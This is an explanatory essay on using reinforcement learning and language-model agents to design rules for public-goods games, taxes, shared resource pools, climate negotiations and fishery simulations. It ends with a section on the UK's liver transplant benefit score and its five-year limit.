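3. They trained another network to divide the fund. Its inputs are the four players' endowments and contributions in the current round, and its outputs are four shares that add up to 100%. Virtual players played ten rounds under this network's rule and ten under a rival rule, and a formula predicted their votes. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network 10,000 times to raise the predicted number of votes, using 512 games under its rule each time.
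4. They tested the result on new people, added the new data to the old, and repeated the process.

The formula for predicting votes has the same form as the one for reward models:

P(votes for A) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.4(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are a player's total payouts under rules A and B, each divided by that player's endowment. If *a* is greater than *b* by one, the player votes for A with a probability of about 80%. For a player with 2 coins, a difference of one means two extra coins over the game, and for a player with 10 it means ten extra coins. So a coin paid to the poorer player does as much for the predicted vote as five coins paid to the richer one. The researchers chose this formula because payouts relative to endowment had best predicted people's votes in the pilots.

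They also needed a strong rival to train against. They defined a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*:

payout = *v* × (relative part) + (1 − *v*) × (absolute part)

absolute part = 1.6 × [*w* × own contribution + (1 − *w*) × average contribution of the others]

The relative part has the same form but uses the fraction of their endowment that each player contributes, scaled so that the payouts use up the fund. When *w* is 1, each player's payout depends only on their own behaviour, and the rule is libertarian if *v* is 0 and liberal egalitarian if *v* is 1. When *w* is one-quarter, all players get equal shares. The liberal egalitarian rule did best in simulated elections between rules from this family. Koster and colleagues report in their preprint that these elections produced no cycles like those that trapped the three households in the village.

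### The rule that emerged, and how people voted

The trained rule broadly follows the liberal egalitarian principle, basing payouts on the fraction of their coins that players contribute. The main difference is that anyone who contributes less than about half gets almost nothing back. The richer player in the worked round, who put in 5 of 10 coins, would be close to this threshold. The rule combines help for people who start with less, an idea associated with the left, with a penalty for free riders that many conservatives would recognise.

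In each test, people played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted.

| Rival | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" virtual players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The preprint gives the last figure as 63.3%.

The result against the liberal egalitarian rule is the most informative, because that was the strongest of the three philosophical rivals. The trained rule's lead came largely from games in which everybody had 10 coins, where it won 64.5% of votes. These games had no inherited inequality to correct, and the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules were identical, since players who contributed the same fraction also contributed the same number of coins. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues,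 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, explains that the trained rule overpaid generous players in these games, presumably because this taught people sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

When endowments were unequal, voters were almost evenly split. The trained rule won about 51% of the votes across the four unequal versions, based on adding up the counts in the preprint. In the two most unequal versions together it won 47.4%, which was not reliably different from half. That figure combines 51.8% in games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 and 43.5% in games with 10, 2, 2 and 2. In the preprint's simulations of the most unequal version, the liberal egalitarian rule was the best available. A player with 2 coins can contribute only none, half or all of them, which leaves less room for a cleverer rule to improve on the simple one. For sharing between rich and poor, then, the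 training mainly produced a rule that philosophers already had.

To test whether the human data had been necessary, the researchers trained another rule on "rational" virtual players, which adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players. This failed with real people because the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone to share. When endowments were equal, the rule did about as well as the one trained with human data.

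To compare the AI system with human referees, the researchers recruited 61 people who had played before and trained them for up to an hour. These referees divided the fund in each round and earned £2 for every vote they won. The researchers delayed the AI system's decisions so that players would not prefer it for being faster, and the players did not know which referee was human. The human referees responded less than the AI system to how much players contributed. They gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had, and were more reluctant to leave the richer player with a very small payout.

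These referees had three full practice games with virtual players, while the network had trained on over five million. Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment, and the referees could also remember how players had behaved earlier, which the network could not. The test also used only the version with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. It shows that the network could beat briefly trained amateurs at winning votes in that game, a much narrower skill than designing a tax system.

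### What the researchers still decided

Koster and colleagues chose votes as the objective to keep their own values out of the rule. One of them, Oliver Hauser, said in a University of Exeter press release (2022) that the AI "only discovered these policies by learning to maximise human votes". This is true of the penalty for low contributions, which nobody wrote into the objective. But voters can only choose among options that someone has set up, and several of the researchers' decisions favoured particular values.

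The design of the game mattered most. One player received 10 coins by chance, so the voters had little reason to think that player deserved them. They might have been less willing to redistribute the coins if the player had earned them by solving puzzles. Nozick would also object, because his theory depends on how people came to own what they have, and the game makes this the same for everyone.

Everyone in the game can also afford to contribute, so a player who puts in less than half has chosen to, which makes a harsh penalty look reasonable. But a household that spends its whole income on rent and food has nothing to put into a common fund, and the trained rule would return almost nothing to it. Dworkin's distinction between choice and luck would favour that household, but nothing in the network's inputs shows why somebody contributed little.

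The researchers also chose the voters, who were people in the UK and the US doing paid tasks on two online platforms. After voting, they answered questions about the two rules, including which was fairer and which would make them personally better off. The preprint reports that the answer about personal gain was by far the best predictor of how they voted. The votes are therefore better evidence of who expected to benefit than of what people considered just. A designer who wanted judgments about justice could have asked people to vote before they knew whether they would be the richer player, which would have given them a reason to consider both positions.

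People also chose the rival rules that the AI had to beat, and the preprint presents this as a safeguard because it leaves humans some control. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method that doesn't need researchers to supply rival rules. People play two games under a random rule and vote for the one they liked better. The researchers train virtual players on these results, use those players to train a better rule, and repeat the process with new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong human-designed rivals. This removes one way for researchers to influence the result, but somebody still has to choose the game and the voters. According to the review, researchers must decide which groups to sample and how to combine their preferences.

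### Three votes against one

If three poorer players can always outvote a richer one, a rule that maximises votes might take the richer player's money. In the worked round, giving the whole fund to the three poorer players would pay them 5.9 coins each, compared with 5.0 under the liberal egalitarian rule, so they would have a selfish reason to vote for it.

The poorer players hold back because they need the richer player to keep contributing. If that player stops, the fund shrinks to 9.6 coins and the poorer players get 3.2 each. The rule trained on rational players failed in roughly this way. The objective also gives the richer player's vote some weight, because the training maximised the total number of votes, not the chance of winning a majority. A rule that pleased all four players would score higher than one that pleased three. In the experiment, a rule's chance of being used in the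 final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so a rule that only one player voted for still had a 25% chance of being used.

The majority's need for a minority's contributions doesn't protect the minority if it is poor. Suppose three players have 10 coins each, a fourth has 2, and all contribute everything. The fund is 51.2 coins, so equal shares would be 12.8 each. If the three richer players exclude the fourth, they get about 17.1 each. The excluded player may then stop contributing, but the three still get 16 each, more than with equal shares, so the vote doesn't discourage them from giving the poorest player nothing.

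Koster and colleagues recognise this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in their experiment because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in realistic distributions of income. This is a fair point about a game with one rich player, but it doesn't apply to a disabled minority or a small ethnic group whose needs cost the majority money. The researchers suggest that the objective could also include protection for minorities, as constitutions and laws do. That would help, but the people who wrote the protection could not leave it to the same majority vote to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly. They would have to make the choice of values that the method was supposed to avoid.

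### The word "democratic"

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name Democratic AI. They describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves much more than finding the most popular policy. Voters also choose leaders, organise to advance their interests, and argue with one another. Deliberation may change people's preferences, but a system that adds up existing preferences doesn't allow for this. They worry that using the word "democratic" loosely could make rule by technical experts look like rule by citizens.

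Unlike most voters, the players had experienced both policies before choosing. They therefore knew more about how the rules affected their own earnings, but they had no chance to hear why another player thought a rule unfair. Tacchetti and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They write that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", and hope that language models can help people deliberate as well as vote.

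Koster and colleagues also say that their results do not support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives could adopt or reject. To make this more practical, they gave the network no memory, so its rule can be described by showing how the richer and poorer players' contributions determine their shares of the fund. A legislator could inspect that description before voting on the rule. The players' impressions are weaker evidence that people understand the rule. Players rated it more transparent and predictable than equal sharing, but few rules could be easier to predict than equal sharing, and the players may have given good ratings to the rule they liked.

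### The AI Economist and later simulations

Before Democratic AI, researchers at the software company Salesforce trained an AI system to set taxes in a simulated economy. The published version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), describes simulated workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The workers differ in how much they earn from building. Each learns by reinforcement to increase its after-tax income while avoiding unnecessary work. A planner, also trained by reinforcement, sets the tax rate for each income band and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

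The two kinds of learning interfere with each other, because the best way to work depends on the taxes and the best taxes depend on how people work. The researchers reduced this problem by training the workers under a wide range of random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

Here the designers chose the objective directly. One version of the planner maximised the workers' average welfare, weighted towards those on low incomes, and another maximised equality multiplied by productivity. Zheng and colleagues compared the results with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same rates. In the house-building world with four workers, it beat the formula by 8% on the first objective and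 12% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 9%, according to *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a preprint with fuller results.

The preprint also reports that the Saez formula always produced higher weighted welfare than a simplified version of US federal income tax, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity.

In the four-worker world, the planner set the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest rates just below and just above that range. The workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes. Someone who earns 300 coins in one year and nothing in the next pays the highest rates on about 120 coins, while someone who earns 150 in both years pays them on about 220. The planner's taxes produced higher welfare even after the workers had learned to do this. Tacchetti and colleagues,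 who include one of the AI Economist's developers, doubt that voters would accept its taxes, because the rates on some lower incomes reached 80%.

An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), claimed that its AI-designed tax balanced equality and productivity 16% better than existing tax systems in simulation. When people recruited online replaced the simulated workers, an AI-designed tax achieved about the same balance as the Saez formula, although it did better on welfare weighted towards low incomes. This fits Koster and colleagues' finding that rules trained on rational players can work less well with real ones. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real-world use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results depend on people responding to tax only in the ways the simulation allows. The simulated workers could not hide income,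 for example.

More recent work replaces the simulated workers or planners with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner achieved the best result of the four tax systems it simulated, ahead of the Saez formula. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to simulate a hundred workers, each with an invented biography and with earning capacities matched to US census data, and had another copy of the model adjust the tax rates. They claim in the abstract that the resulting taxes improved on the Saez formula, but in the introduction they say only that the two produced similar welfare.

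In one version, the simulated workers voted each year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, after reading statements from both. This resembles Democratic AI without any human voters. In another version, the model judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowered the welfare that the planner was trying to maximise. Some workers' biographies contain political opinions, such as an entrepreneur's view that higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success", so a planner could raise its score by cutting taxes for workers whose biographies made them dislike tax. Census data can show how many entrepreneurs there are and what they earn, but not what they think about tax, so whoever writes the biographies has to supply those opinions.

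## An AI manager for a shared resource, and what "sustainable" means

In the Democratic AI game, players received new coins every round, so one bad round did no lasting damage. But in a fishery or a loan fund, what people take this year affects how much there is next year. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI manager to run a shared pool of this kind. Several of them had worked on Democratic AI, and they again trained the system with virtual players, but its objective was now the total amount that players took home instead of the number of votes.

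### A pool that players have to refill

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 coins and can never hold more. Each round, the manager divides some or all of it among them. Each player keeps part of the offer as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If the manager divides a full pool and everyone keeps two-sevenths of what they receive, the group earns 57 coins and the other 143 grow back to 200. Doing this for 40 rounds earns the group almost 2,300 coins, while keeping everything in the first round ends the game with earnings of 200.

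Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource. Many people draw on it, and it collapses if they leave too little in it or put too little back. Koster and colleagues wrote three simple rules for managing it.

Under equal shares, the manager offers each player a quarter of the pool. This encourages free riding, as it did in the Democratic AI game, because a player who returns a coin gets back only 0.35 of a coin in the next offer. In this game, free riding also empties the pool.

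Under proportional shares, a player who contributed a third of the coins returned in the last round gets a third of the pool in this one. Nobody can free-ride on the others, but a player who returns too little in one round has trouble recovering. Suppose three players each return 40 of their 50 coins and the fourth returns 10. The pool becomes 182, and the manager offers 56 to each of the three and 14 to the fourth, who would have to return everything for about four rounds to get back to nearly 50. A player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return and is permanently excluded.

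The third rule, a mixed one, averages the other two.

### How the trained manager did

The researchers built their virtual players from 537 games between real people. They trained a neural network to make offers that would maximise the virtual players' total takings over 40 rounds. The network receives the level of the pool and the last round's offers and returns. It also has a memory, so its offers can depend on how a player behaved in earlier rounds. In the first test, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each kind of management. The players were not told how many rounds there would be.

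| Management | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players | Gini coefficient of takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained manager | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Groups under the trained manager earned about 150% more than those under proportional shares, the best of the three simple rules, and their members' earnings were more equal. Inequality was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because the pool usually collapsed before anyone had earned much.

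The manager, however, kept all four players in the game to the end only slightly more often than the mixed rule did, and the average number of active players was not reliably higher. More than a third of its games still ended with an empty pool.

When the pool was full, the manager made fairly equal offers. When it was low, the manager concentrated the offers on players likely to refill it. To check that the level of the pool was causing this, the researchers fed the manager false readings in games with virtual players, and its offers changed accordingly. When players returned too little, the manager usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a more generous offer. Koster and colleagues compare this to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy that punishes cheats but soon forgives them, and that succeeds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

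They also think the manager encouraged people to cooperate, because the size of an offer predicted how much the player returned in the same round. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a player who receives more can also return more.

### A simple rule in place of the network

Koster and colleagues then tried to write down what the network had learned. Their simple rule gives player *i* the offer

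offer = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (*i*'s last return / everyone's last returns)

where *R* is the level of the pool and *w* is the weight on equal shares. They tried many ways of linking the weight to the pool and chose the one that earned virtual players the most:

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

Because the exponent is so high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The weight on equal shares is close to zero at 100 units, about 0.10 at 180, 0.32 at 190 and 1 at 200. The researchers found that switching to equal shares any earlier left returning players with offers too small for them to take part properly.

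Suppose one player keeps all 50 coins in the first round and the other three return 40 each, then 45, then 48:

| Round | Pool | *w* | Offer to the player who kept everything | Offer to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 168 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 189 | 0.29 | 13.6 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The rule excludes the player for one round, readmits them with a small offer and then restores full equality. Proportional shares would have excluded them permanently.

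Players can also exploit the manager's forgiveness. If the player in the example keeps the two small offers as well, they earn almost 65 coins in three rounds, while each of the others earns about 31. The player can repeat this from round 4, but only as long as the other three keep refilling the pool. Players were practically told about this strategy, because they read in the instructions that the manager tends to give to everyone when the pool is well stocked, however little they have put back.

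In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under the simple rule as under the trained manager, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the manager on a larger set of games and compared it with the rule, using 80 groups for each. Groups earned more under the retrained manager, but their earnings were less equal.

The players preferred the simple rule, even though the other system did better on the researchers' objective. They rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

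The comparison was uneven, though. Players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked. Koster and colleagues deliberately told players under the trained manager less, saying only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the manager it had played under, whereas the voters in the Democratic AI experiment had tried both rules. People may have preferred the simple rule itself, or they may have preferred having an explanation. An official choosing between the two systems might not care which, because a neural network's policy is hard to explain in any case.

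A final experiment tested whether the retrained manager's success would wear off as people got used to it. Groups played three games in a row, each with at least 25 rounds and then a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Takings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained manager but fell under proportional shares, even though those players had read that keeping 29% would preserve the pool forever.

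Gentler methods seem to wear off. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) had groups of four decide how many tokens to take from a shared resource in each of ten rounds. For the first five rounds, they filled in a suggested number that players could change. A suggestion of 11, close to the best amount for the group, reduced what people took only for a time. A suggestion of 23, which would leave everyone with nothing if all four followed it, increased what people took for somewhat longer. The AI manager had much more power, because it decided what each player received.

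### What the manager was trying to maximise

The title of Koster and colleagues' article uses "sustainable", but their objective did not include the state of the pool. The network earned one point for every coin a player kept, and anything left in the pool at the end was lost, so a healthy pool mattered only because it could pay out more coins later.

For most of the game, this makes no difference, because keeping takings high requires preserving the pool. In the last round it no longer does, and the objective favours offering everything to the players least likely to return it. The trained manager doesn't seem to have learned to do this. In simulations without the 40-round limit, its games lasted 271 rounds on average, though with wide variation, compared with 105 under proportional shares. But that was a fortunate by-product of the training, and a system better at maximising its objective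 might have emptied the pool in the last round.

One remedy is to include the units left in the pool at the end in the objective, with each worth *v* coins. A coin that a player keeps in the last round then counts as 1, and a coin returned counts as 1.4*v*, provided that the pool isn't full. Refilling the pool therefore scores higher than emptying it if *v* is above about 0.71, and lower if *v* is below that. Somebody has to choose *v*, and the choice depends on what they think sustainability is for.

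The best-known definition comes from the 1987 report of a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Norwegian prime minister. It called development sustainable if it meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Koster and colleagues' game has no future generations, because the same four people play from beginning to end. Whoever damages the pool also suffers from the damage. To test a manager by Brundtland's standard, researchers could give the pool to four new players every 40 rounds and judge the manager by how well the later groups did.

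The definition also leaves open what each generation has to pass on. Supporters of weak sustainability, such as the economist Robert Solow, say that people may use up a natural resource if they replace it with something of equal value, such as machines, schools or savings. A village could sell all its fish and build a port, as long as the port gave later villagers at least as good a living.

Supporters of strong sustainability say that some natural stocks have no substitute. The ecological economist Herman Daly pointed out that more boats are no use once the fish have gone. The same argument applies to a stable climate or a species, which nobody can buy back later. A designer who took this view would bar the manager from letting the pool fall below some minimum, however many coins doing so would earn.

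Weak sustainability is more flexible, but it depends on people actually making the replacement. Nauru, a small Pacific state, mined most of its phosphate and put part of the income into a trust fund for later generations, then lost most of the fund through mismanagement. Koster and colleagues' objective is looser than either standard, because a coin counts as a success whether the player invests it or spends it.

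The game's pool also differs from most natural resources because it grows only when people take from it and put something back, so units the manager doesn't hand out earn nothing. The researchers found in early trials that the best rules always handed out the whole pool. Fish multiply when left in the sea, so a fishery manager often has to keep boats in harbour. The experiment is therefore better evidence about running a loan fund, which depends on repayment, than about conserving a wild stock.

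### People who cannot vote, and the discount rate

Training a system on votes, as in Democratic AI, would not solve the problem of future generations, because people who are not yet born can't vote and nobody can train virtual players to imitate them. They also can't bargain with us or return a favour, so selfish parties lack the usual reasons to cooperate with them. Any protection they have comes from the concern of people alive now.

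The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the further difficulty that a large change of policy affects who meets whom, and so which people are born. Someone living in a depleted world a century from now may owe their existence to the policy that depleted it, so they can't easily say it left them worse off. Most philosophers still think the policy could be wrong, but they disagree about why.

Economists usually handle the future with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a cost or benefit for every year before it arrives. A loss *L* that occurs in *n* years counts today as

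*L* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ

A loss of 1 million in 100 years therefore counts as about 249,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about 12,000 at 4.5%. A government using the lower rate would be willing to spend about twenty times as much now to prevent the same loss.

These two rates roughly represent the positions of Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, and William Nordhaus, an American economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate. Both build up the rate from the same formula:

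*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, *g* is how fast people are getting richer, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as they do. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and *g* at 1.3%, which gives 1.4%. In recent versions of his climate model, Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 1.45 for η, which gives roughly 4.5% with growth of about 2.1%.

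Stern argued that there is no good reason to care less about people because they were born later. He included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity will have died out. If nobody were getting richer, a loss of 1 million would count as 905,000 at Stern's value of δ and 226,000 at Nordhaus's. The remaining gap, a factor of about five, comes from the other two numbers, which reflect the idea that a loss hurts rich people less than poor ones. Discounting for this reason assumes that our descendants will be richer, which is less certain if the loss is severe damage to the climate.

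Nordhaus thought the rate should match how people actually save and what investments earn. If money grows at 4.5%, then 12,000 invested today will be worth about a million in 100 years. Spending 200,000 to prevent the loss would waste money that could have made future people far better off. This is a strong argument if somebody actually invests the 12,000, nobody spends it for a century, and it then goes to the people who suffer the loss. It also assumes that money can make up for what they lost, which supporters of strong sustainability deny.

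The trained manager gave the same value to a coin in round 40 as to a coin in round 1, but no value to anything after round 40. Designers can easily overlook a time limit like this, because they can set the discount rate to zero and still ignore everyone who comes after the last year counted.

### Simulated climate negotiations

Nordhaus also helped develop RICE, a model of the economy and climate that divides the world into regions. Such models usually calculate what the regions ought to do. For example, *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RICE50+, a version with 57 regions that maximises one measure of social welfare as if a single decision-maker were in charge. No such decision-maker exists, and a region may do better by letting others cut emissions.

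*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a model in which each region uses reinforcement learning to pursue its own interests. In each step, which represents about five years, the regions first negotiate, then decide how much to save, how far to cut emissions, and what to trade and tax at the border. The regions are fictitious, but the model is fitted to real data.

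An agreement in RICE-N can remove options. If a region agrees to cut emissions by at least 20%, the program no longer lets it choose a smaller cut. Zhang and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since no authority can force a country to keep its word. They suggest versions in which regions can see which others broke an agreement and punish them, or in which regions build reputations.

Researchers can use the model to compare ways of negotiating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that two procedures tested in 2025, deals between pairs of regions and a form of climate club, led to materially different climates and economies, although both started from the same simulated world. Whoever writes the rules of a negotiation can therefore affect its result.

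In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) looked at enforcement. Four identical simulated countries made deals in pairs each year from 2016 to 2085, and some versions of the simulation penalized them for breaking a deal. The table shows the range of scores over three runs. The scores are negative because they measure the total cost of climate damage and climate policy, so a score closer to zero is better.

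| Penalty for breaking a deal | Group's score | Highest average commitment (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 0.32 |

If all four had made the same fixed effort, they would have scored −87.1. Deals without penalties did worse than that, since each country gained by doing less than its share. Low and medium penalties did better. High penalties stopped countries from breaking promises, but partly because the countries promised so little.

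The researchers call this a proof of concept. Its four countries are identical, so it leaves out the arguments about wealth and blame that dominate real talks. The Paris Agreement also relies on openness and reputation instead of central penalties. The time limit is the most revealing detail for sustainability. The countries barely discounted the future, but the model counted climate damage only until 15 years after the last round, so harm to people from warming after 2100 had no effect on what the countries learned.

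### Language models sharing a lake

Other researchers have asked whether AI agents can look after a shared resource without a manager. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double after each month's catch, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake without shrinking the stock. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Other versions involve a pasture and a polluted river.

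The best of the fifteen models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53% of its runs. More than half of the models never did. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33%.

Agents did better when the researchers told them what would happen if everyone took too much. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues repeated some of the tests in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) and found that large models could succeed with or without this message, while smaller ones failed without it. The message encourages moral reasoning ("what if everybody did that?"), but it also states exactly how much the group can safely take, so some of the improvement may have come from agents not having to calculate that amount themselves.

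These models are now old, and more recent experiments have concentrated on giving the agents institutions. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, let agents elect a leader each round based on a proposed policy. These groups collected 55% more and survived more than twice as long as groups with no leader. But among GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, groups with a permanent, appointed leader who cared about the whole group collected more than groups with elections and shared it more equally. Groups with a permanent, highly competitive leader never survived to the end. The main benefit of elections was that agents could avoid such leaders.

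In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents that fished from a shared lake write binding laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with these laws, though the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

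Agents could have saved some of these groups by expelling members, but although they often proposed this, they usually voted it down. Their votes depended heavily on how a law was presented. In a test with one fixed law, 8% of votes favoured it when a preview showed who would have to leave at once, compared with 55% when the removal would happen later. Groups that started with 100 units in a common treasury did much better, with 27.5% surviving, nearly all with all five members.

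Rehm's measure of survival also involves a judgment about who counts, since a resource can last indefinitely while fewer and fewer people benefit from it. The measure records deliberate removals separately from starvation, so a group that expels two members and feeds the other three is classed as having survived. Koster and colleagues likewise counted a game as sustained if one player was left.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) connect overuse to discounting. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve that refilled over time. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity running, and they could not communicate. The researchers tested small or mid-sized models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed energy, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% higher.

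The researchers calculated that even purely selfish users would preserve the reserve for their own later benefit if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The models behaved more like users who cared much less about the future, although nobody had told them to. A designer may carefully choose a discount rate for the official objective and then give the work to agents whose behaviour implies a different one.

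### Real quotas

None of these systems sets quotas for a real fishery or river. Koster and colleagues suggest starting where experiments are safe, such as queues in an amusement park or rewards for contributing to an online community.

Governments already use formulas written by people to manage natural stocks. Iceland bases its yearly cod quota mainly on 20% of the estimated weight of cod aged four and over, and lowers that percentage if the spawning stock falls too far. Like Koster and colleagues' simple rule, the formula depends on how much is left, but it sets only the fleet's total catch. Iceland divides that catch through a separate system of quotas that boat owners can buy and sell, so people can argue about fair shares without reopening the question of how many fish to leave in the sea.

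Iceland's scientists also have to estimate the stock, while the AI manager always had an exact count of the pool. With an exponent of 22, even a small counting error would change the offers a lot. If inspectors mistook a full pool of 200 units for one of 190, a 5% error, the weight on equal shares would drop from 1 to 0.32, and players who had returned little would lose most of their offer.

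## Organ allocation: choosing what to maximise

Transplant services use formulas to choose between individual patients, rather than to set a total for a whole group as Iceland's cod formula does, because there are too few donated organs for everyone who needs one. The UK has used such a formula for many of its donated livers since March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

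According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three goals for the new national scheme. It could offer each liver to the patient likely to die soonest without it (need), the one who would live longest with it (utility), or the one whose life it would extend the most (benefit). Das found the same three welfare principles in other institutions. The health service chose benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, says on its page *National Liver Offering Scheme* that the health service expected donated livers to provide more years of life and fewer people to die waiting.

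### How the liver score works

When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible adult. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe the calculation. It uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, such as their ages and the patient's latest blood results. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and another how long they would survive with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

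benefit = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant

Both predictions count only the next five years. Suppose a patient's chance of being alive, averaged over those years, is 90% with the transplant and 40% without it. The expected years of life are 4.5 and 2, so the benefit is 2.5 years. The health service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, then to the next if that patient or their doctors decline.

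The score decides only some liver transplants. Doctors at a nearby centre choose who receives a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped, and such donors provide about half of all livers offered. Children, people whose livers suddenly fail and people who need several organs have their own priority lists. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, UK hospitals carried out about 6,600 transplants from deceased donors. Excluding the first months of the pandemic, about 2,400 livers went to patients whom the score had selected by name, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Refusals are also common. Among patients who received any offers by name, the median number of offers was two, and one patient received 34.

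### Two patients and a five-year limit

The limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose Priya would live 4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while Frank would live 1 year without one and 8 with one.

| Goal | What it compares | Priya | Frank | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Years without a transplant | 4 | 1 | Frank |
| Utility | Years with a transplant | 30 | 8 | Priya |
| Benefit over a lifetime | Years gained | 26 | 7 | Priya |
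| Benefit within five years | Years gained, up to year five | 1 | 4 | Frank |

With the limit, both patients count as living five years with a transplant, so Priya gains 5 − 4 = 1 year and Frank gains 5 − 1 = 4. The calculation leaves out the 25 years Priya would live after the fifth. The scheme is meant to maximise benefit, but in this case it gives the same result as a scheme based on need.

That may still be the right choice. If another suitable liver arrives in two years, Priya will be alive to receive it, whereas Frank will die before then without a transplant, so offering him the first one saves both. A rule that gives each liver to whoever would gain most from it can therefore save fewer years of life overall than one that considers who can wait. But livers are scarce, and when the next one arrives there may be another patient like Frank. Priya could be passed over repeatedly until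 she was nearly as ill as he was.

Public explanations of the score differ. The British Liver Trust describes it as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. Priya and Frank would tie on that definition, because both would certainly be alive in five years with a transplant and dead without one. Narayanan and colleagues use both descriptions but give their figures in years.

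The developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that. This is understandable, since a forecast of Priya's survival 30 years from now would be very uncertain. But leaving out the years after that five-year period treats them as worth nothing, which is less plausible than any reasonable estimate.

### Younger patients

About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so expected survival within the five-year limit is about 4.5 years for most groups. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the model of survival after a transplant barely affects the ranking, and that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. Younger patients are likely to survive longer without a transplant, so they tend to have lower scores.

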